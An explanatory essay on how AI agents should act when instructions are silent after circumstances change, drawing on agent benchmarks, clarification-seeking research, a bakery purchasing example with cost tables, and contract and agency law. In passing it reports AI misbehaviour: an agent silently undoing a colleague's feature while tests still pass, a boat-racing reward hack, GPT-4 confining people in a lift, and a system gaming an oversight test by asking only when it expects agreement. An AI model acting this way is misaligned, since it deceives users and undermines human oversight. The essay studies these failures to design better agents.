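| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% |

In one case a colleague added a feature while the agent was working. The agent used the feature at first, then removed it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests passed, so a user who looked only at those would have thought the job had gone well.

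Part of the gap in the table comes from the scoring. After a change, an agent also had to show that it had looked at the current state of the system, and it failed the task if it failed any one check. In one case the code passed the original tests, but the agent had not rechecked its evidence after its last edit and had changed more than the task allowed. No system scored above zero when a tool changed or when earlier evidence went out of date, which may partly reflect how strict these checks are. But the drop is too large and too consistent to come from scoring alone.

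SWE-Shift tried to help five of the systems by announcing the change, showing them the current state, and deleting the earlier conversation. Together these steps raised the share of cases in which an agent succeeded both with and without the change by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11 and 18 percent. Deleting the earlier conversation helped most in four of the five systems, which suggests that an agent can stick to a plan that no longer fits because of what it has already read and done.

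These scenarios measure whether an agent adapts, not whether it asks. Each had at least one solution the agent could reach with its own tools. In Taylor v Caldwell, by contrast, no amount of skill would have produced a hall for the concerts, and someone had to decide what the parties wanted instead.

Other researchers have built tests around other kinds of change. In a purchasing task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), messages that arrive while the agent is working raise the budget limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and replace the approved supplier, so the agent has new instructions if it notices them. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) keeps the goal the same but changes the computer system without telling the agent. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) uses series of tasks in which rules, resources or permissions change partway, so a person who could authorise an action earlier may no longer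 be able to.

Users seldom complain about this problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies reports of failed tasks. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 13 percent of them and failed to adapt when circumstances changed in only 0.5 percent (35 reports). Such failures may be rare because most tasks are short. They may also be underreported, because users can't report a change they don't know about, such as the disappearance of a colleague's work.

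### Teaching agents to ask

A developer can try prompting a model to ask for clarification more often. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model separately rate, at each step, its confidence in the next action and its doubt about whether the request is complete. The agent asks the user if the doubt rating passes a set level. On simulated household tasks, half of them with missing details, this method did 73 percent better than a single confidence score on a measure that combines asking when necessary and not asking otherwise.

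This method works better for vague instructions than for changed facts. A clerk told to put up posters for a concert might be sure that he can do it and that the order is complete, even though the hall has burned down. A third score, for whether the facts behind the request still hold, might catch this.

Another option is to train the model. In September, Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, did this with a small model that answers questions about documents. During training, the model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question. It lost 0.3 for answering an ambiguous question without asking, or for asking about a clear one. It also earned points according to how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed copy of the model gave to the correct answer:

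gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raised that probability from 20 to 60 percent, the gain would be log 3, or about 1.1. A question whose reply did not change the probability would have a gain of zero.

On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on about 87 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26 percent of the clear ones. With ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good conversations, the same model never asked. Only about 16 percent of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 questions the trained model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. About three in five of its requests would be unnecessary, and a user who gets that many may start to approve everything without reading.

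The training also depends on labels that mark each question as clear or ambiguous. For changed facts, developers could create labels by altering something partway through a task, as the SWE-Shift team did, and then reward the agent for asking only when its own tools couldn't settle the matter. Because the agent would practise only on changes the developers had thought of, they would need to test it on kinds of change left out of the training to see whether it had learned to notice others.

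## Choose a default for an AI agent whose instructions are silent

An agent that notices a change still needs a rule for what to do next. Suppose a bakery owner tells an AI purchasing agent to order a tonne of liquid egg from her usual supplier every Monday. The order has always cost about $5,000. After an outbreak of bird flu, the supplier doubles its price overnight, and early on Monday the agent is about to spend $10,000. The owner set no price limit because she never thought she needed one.

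*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a real shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Riedl and Desai note that an instruction to buy groceries seems to include getting them as cheaply as possible, but after a bird flu outbreak the agent must also weigh a high price against going without a staple food.

### How far the comparison with contracts goes

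*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the goals people give AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. The paper is about reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour in some kinds of training, but most of the reasons also apply to instructions in plain English. Designers can't imagine every situation, they save effort by leaving things out, and some aims are hard to describe. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to go in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

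Contracts also have gaps because one party gains by keeping quiet, as the buyer of the cow in Sherwood v Walker may have done. This mostly doesn't apply to an AI agent's instructions. The bakery owner, for example, has no reason to hide her price limit from her own agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that designers don't bargain with their machines and should share a goal with them, though a badly specified goal can still put the two in conflict.

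Another difference is that the agent has no money to lose. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a human agent who is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery spends $150, and may have to pay the extra $50 himself. Software can't pay, so the loss falls on the bakery, on the company that provides the agent, or on outsiders. So comparing what insurance would cost the agent and the owner doesn't help in choosing what the agent should do.

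The superior-risk-bearer test could still divide losses between the owner and the provider. A provider with thousands of customers could pool the risk by raising its fees slightly and paying for occasional mistakes. But if all its agents run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once when the price of eggs doubles, and pooling would then protect the provider no better than it protected Westinghouse.

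Unlike a court, the agent can usually ask the owner before it spends anything. The argument that carries over best from contract theory is therefore about what each side knows and which side a default should push to speak up.

### Five possible defaults

The agent could follow its instructions literally and place the order at $10,000. This resembles strict enforcement of a promise and has a similar advantage, since the owner knows exactly what the agent will do and can add a limit if she dislikes it. One broad limit, such as "never spend more than $6,000", would cover price rises from causes she did not foresee. The limit would not help if the supplier kept its price but switched to a lower grade of egg.

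A majoritarian default would have the agent do what most bakeries would want, perhaps buying a few days' supply and looking for another supplier. Arbel and Hoffman's experiment suggests that language models are good at guessing the usual terms of a deal and much worse at spotting an unusual one. This bakery may be unusual, either because it has promised 400 cakes for a wedding on Friday or because it already has plenty of egg in the freezer.

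Under a tailored default, the agent would use its owner's messages, orders and accounts to work out what she would want. It would need access to those records, and they may be misleading. If she paid an extra $200 for butter last year without complaint, that is weak evidence that she would accept an extra $5,000 now, just as a mill's patience with harmless delays is weak evidence that it would tolerate a costly one.

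The last two defaults are to ask the owner and to stop, which means placing no order until she gives new instructions. Even stopping is a guess about what she wants, since she may be angrier if the bakery runs out of egg on Wednesday than if it overpays.

To choose among these defaults, it helps to compare what the agent and the owner know. The agent knows that the price has doubled and the owner doesn't, but the agent may not know what she knows about the wedding and the freezer. Carrying on literally and stopping both push her to give clearer instructions beforehand, much as a penalty default does, because an owner who dislikes the result will write a limit. That works for a price rise, which anyone can foresee in general terms. But as Ayres and Gertner conceded, no default can prompt people to deal with an event they never consider.

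Once the event has happened, the agent should message the owner without waiting to be asked, giving the old price, the new price, the deadline for ordering, and what it will do if she doesn't reply. If the message read only "Shall I place the weekly order?", she wouldn't learn that the price had changed and would probably say yes. A penalty default can't make software disclose this information, so the developer has to train or design the agent to do so.

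### Comparing the costs

Suppose the agent puts the chance that the owner would not want the order at 10 percent. If it orders anyway and is wrong, she has wasted $5,000. The average cost of acting is then:

10% × $5,000 = $500

A question takes a few minutes of her time, worth $20. If the agent stops and waits for her to notice, the delay costs $200 on average, mostly for rush deliveries. Asking is the cheapest of the three options, and it would remain cheaper than acting unless the chance of a wrong guess fell below 0.4 percent.

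| Situation | Act | Ask | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order wastes $5,000 | $500 | $20 | $200 | Ask |
| Wrong order wastes $100 | $10 | $20 | $200 | Act, then report |
| Nobody can answer, and stopping costs $200 | $500 | – | $200 | Stop |
| Nobody can answer, and stopping costs $800 | $500 | – | $800 | Act |

The second row might apply on a Monday when the price has risen from $5,000 to $5,100. Asking the owner first would cause her more trouble than the mistake it would prevent. The agent should order, and include the rise in its next report so that she can set a limit if she wants one.

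The agent often doesn't know whether anyone will answer in time. Suppose it asks, and stops if it hears nothing by the deadline. If there is a 25 percent chance of no reply, the expected cost of asking is $20 plus a quarter of the $200 cost of stopping, or $70. Asking is cheaper than stopping right away unless the chance of no reply is above 90 percent.

In the last row, the owner might be on a long flight while the bakery is about to run out of egg and lose a day's sales. Acting costs less than stopping in that case, but only while the chance of a wrong guess is below 16 percent. Suppose tests show that when the agent estimates a 10 percent risk, it is actually wrong 20 percent of the time. Ordering then costs $1,000 on average, which is more than stopping costs, so the agent should stop.

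We have good reason to doubt such estimates. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AI models can read the same rule in different ways. In one of its examples, GPT-4 ran an imaginary lift during an epidemic under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. GPT-4 locked a couple inside to keep them safe, and later let them out because holding them longer might do more harm than good. An agent that has misread its instructions will probably also underestimate the chance that it has misread them.

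He and colleagues got a panel of models to agree more often on 5,000 scenarios by rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the models which method of interpretation to use. But the models could agree on a wrong reading. To check the 10 percent, a developer would have to compare the agent's guesses with what owners say they wanted, and few such answers exist for events without precedent.

The agent should be more reluctant to act if it can't undo the result. An owner who misses one delivery can order again tomorrow, but if the agent signs a year's contract at the new price, she can't use what she learns later to change that decision. Some losses, such as the deletion of the bakery's only copy of its recipes, are also hard to put a price on. When acting risks a loss like this, the agent should wait even if it calculates that acting is slightly better.

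The agent can often reduce the cost of a wrong guess. If the supplier allows cancellation until noon for a $50 fee, the agent can place the order at once and tell the owner. A wrong guess then costs $50, as long as she sees the message in time. Or the agent can buy a fifth of the usual quantity for $2,000 instead of the normal $1,000. A wrong guess then wastes $1,000, which adds $100 to the average cost. The extra delivery adds $60 and asking her once she has landed adds $20, for a total of $180, far below the cost of ordering everything or nothing. This assumes that she can answer before the small order runs out.

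### When questions become too frequent

A charge of $20 per question is too low if the agent asks many. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that seeking clarification burdens the principal and can undermine the value of delegating. In his main example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which site to use, what to sell or whom to sell it to. If the agent asked about every choice, the user would end up running the business.

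People who receive too many requests may also stop reading them, which could be part of why users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its requests. Suppose the bakery owner reads only half the agent's requests and approves the rest blindly. Asking then prevents only half the bad orders, so its average cost rises from $20 to $270, which is more than stopping costs. She has to read at least 64 percent of the requests for asking to cost no more than stopping.

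Asking several questions can therefore do harm even when each one is worth asking on its own. Suppose the agent sends 20 minor questions a week, each costing $20 and preventing an average loss of $25. Together they save $100 a week. But if the extra messages cut the chance that she reads the week's one serious request from 95 to 70 percent, they also add $125 to the average cost of that request. The agent should drop the minor questions or put them all in one message at the end of the day.

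Frequent questions may also irritate the owner into telling the agent to stop asking about prices, which would also let it place the $10,000 order without checking. It is better for the agent to ask her once how much it may spend without checking. If the price moves sharply ten times a year, asking each time costs $200, while asking once for a limit costs $20. Her answer will go out of date, so the agent should ask again after a large change, such as the loss of a major customer.

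Kolt discusses a proposal to train "humble" agents, which treat their principal's goals as uncertain and so are more likely to ask. Such agents need a threshold for asking, or they will ask too many minor questions. Counting questions would also be a poor way to judge an agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input might reveal how well its goals match ours, because a badly aligned system loses more when humans intervene. But they warn that a sophisticated system could exploit this test by asking only when it expects agreement and otherwise acting alone. An evaluator should therefore look at which decisions the agent raises, especially high-stakes ones.

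### What agency law requires of human agents

Courts have long had to decide what a human agent should do when instructions don't cover a situation. The Restatement (Third) of Agency summarizes the modern American rules. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, lets an agent do what the principal's words state or imply, as the agent reasonably understands them "when the agent determines how to act". The bakery's agent would therefore interpret the owner's instruction as of Monday morning, after the price has doubled, rather than as of the day the owner wrote it.

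The section also ranks two of the five defaults. Under its second paragraph, also on Open Casebook, an agent must first follow any meaning it knows the principal has in mind. If it knows of none, it should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. The first step is a tailored default, and the second is closer to a majoritarian one, although a reasonable agent would also consider what it knows about this particular bakery.

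DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, unlike a trustee, who may have to substitute their own view of what is best (*Defining agency and its scope*, 2015). If the bakery owner would stay with her supplier out of loyalty, the agent should not switch to a cheaper one, even if it thinks she is being sentimental.

A human agent cannot always safely keep following instructions literally. Under Section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". The clerk with the concert posters therefore lost his authority when the hall burned down. The bakery agent's position is less clear, because if there is a 90 percent chance that the owner still wants the egg, the agent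 can hardly conclude that she no longer does.

But the agent also has a duty to tell her. Kolt quotes section 8.11, which requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows "the principal would wish to have". The owner would surely wish to know that the price has doubled. If the agent tells her before ordering, she can cancel or change the order, so the duty to inform leads to nearly the same conduct as a default of asking. Kolt adds that agents must sometimes ask for clarification.

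Under a separate rule for emergencies, an agent who meets unforeseen circumstances and can't practicably reach the principal may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss, according to Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*. In a case the Supreme Court of Missouri decided in 1888, a man sent an agent to fetch a Dr McCowen for his sick wife. The agent couldn't get McCowen, and found another doctor rather than ride 14 miles back for instructions. The court held that the emergency justified this, and added that the husband had not sent the second doctor away. If the agent could have telephoned the husband, he would have had a much weaker excuse for not asking.

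Some states also let an agent depart from a clear instruction. Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) allows this when disobeying is "clearly for the interest" of the principal and there is too little time to communicate. The bakery's agent was instructed to buy, so it would need a rule like this to skip the order.

Here the legal tests and the comparison of costs seem to conflict. If nobody can answer and stopping costs $200, the comparison favours stopping. Yet with a 90 percent chance that the owner wants the egg, skipping the order is not clearly in her interest. The conflict arises because the legal tests, read simply, depend on what she would probably want, regardless of how bad a mistake would be. They give a different result if the agent considers whether she would want it to spend $10,000 without checking when waiting would cost only $200. She would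 probably tell it to wait, even though she would probably also have approved the order.

According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a human agent who interprets ambiguous wishes reasonably is not liable if the principal later objects. The principal therefore bears the loss from reasonable mistakes, as the bakery owner does. The threat of liability for unreasonable mistakes keeps human agents careful, but it doesn't deter software. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. Developers will have to design AI agents to take the care that people take under threat of liability.

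The duty to inform is also hard to apply to software because, according to Kolt, it is unclear what an AI agent "knows". The bakery agent may have the new price in its records but never have compared it with the old one. A developer can avoid part of this problem by writing the duty as a check, such as requiring the agent to compare each price with those in the last four orders and report any rise above 20 percent. Such a check works only for the kinds of change that someone has listed.

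Loyalty matters too, even though the agent has no interests of its own. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450, because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A bakery agent whose provider earns a commission on each order might likewise be too quick to decide that the owner wants the egg. DeMott describes the duty of loyalty as a "sticky" default, which a principal can waive only by consenting to a specific act or type of act after learning the material facts. If AI providers had to meet the same standard, a general clause in their terms of service would not waive the duty.

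*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that tries to design AI systems around legal rules, methods of interpretation and legal structures such as agency. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues hope that methods of interpretation can help in novel cases. In the bakery's case, the methods can give different answers. An agent that keeps to the text orders the egg, while one that considers what the egg is for may decide that a smaller order would do. The law's duty to seek clarification is more immediately useful, because it applies whichever method the agent uses.

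### Harm to outsiders

The comparison so far counts only the bakery's costs. Suppose the agent can't reach the owner and is about to buy the last liquid egg in the region, which may leave school kitchens without any. If the average harm to them is $400, the total cost of ordering rises from $500 to $900, and stopping, which costs $800, becomes the better choice. Asking the owner doesn't solve this problem, because the owner may be happy to buy the egg anyway.

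Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A person hired to move the boxes would walk around the vase, even if her contract had no term about vases. She knows that law and custom add terms to her contract, and that if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

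A rule against disturbing anything would be a poor substitute. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will make them worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn, and to count that condemnation against those actions. In the bakery's case, this adds another factor to compare, but it is the hardest to estimate, and the outsiders are rarely available to ask.

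The law gives a firmer limit. Kolt and colleagues propose that AI systems follow the rules that would bind a human in the same position, whether or not those rules legally apply to software. Under this rule, the bakery's agent could not invent a rival offer to get the old price back, however much money the lie would save. They call this a lower bound, and it still permits plenty of harmful but lawful conduct, since a bakery may generally buy the last egg in the region.

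### Principals who disagree

Many agents take instructions from several people. Suppose the bakery's head baker wants the egg at any price, but its finance manager would refuse to pay more than $6,000. Then there is no single answer to what "the principal" would want, and the agent could get the answer it preferred by choosing whom to ask.

Agency law only partly resolves this. One American Law Institute section lets two or more people appoint the same agent for one matter, but doesn't settle whose view prevails. Another covers an agent that acts for both sides of a deal, such as an online marketplace's agent serving both the bakery and the egg supplier. The agent must tell each side that it also acts for the other, and deal fairly with both.

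A result from the economics of incomplete contracts is more useful here. No contract covers everything, so someone needs the authority to decide what it leaves out. In the models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, the joint gain is largest when this authority goes to the party that makes the decisions that matter most to the outcome but can't be specified in a contract. The bakery might therefore let the finance manager decide on any spending above the usual price and the head baker decide on quantities and substitutes.

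The bakery can write that division down once, before any price changes, so that the agent can send each question to the right manager. If the bakery hasn't, the agent should send the same message to both managers, which costs $40 instead of $20. If their answers conflict, the agent can buy a fifth of the usual order to keep the ovens running while the managers resolve the disagreement.
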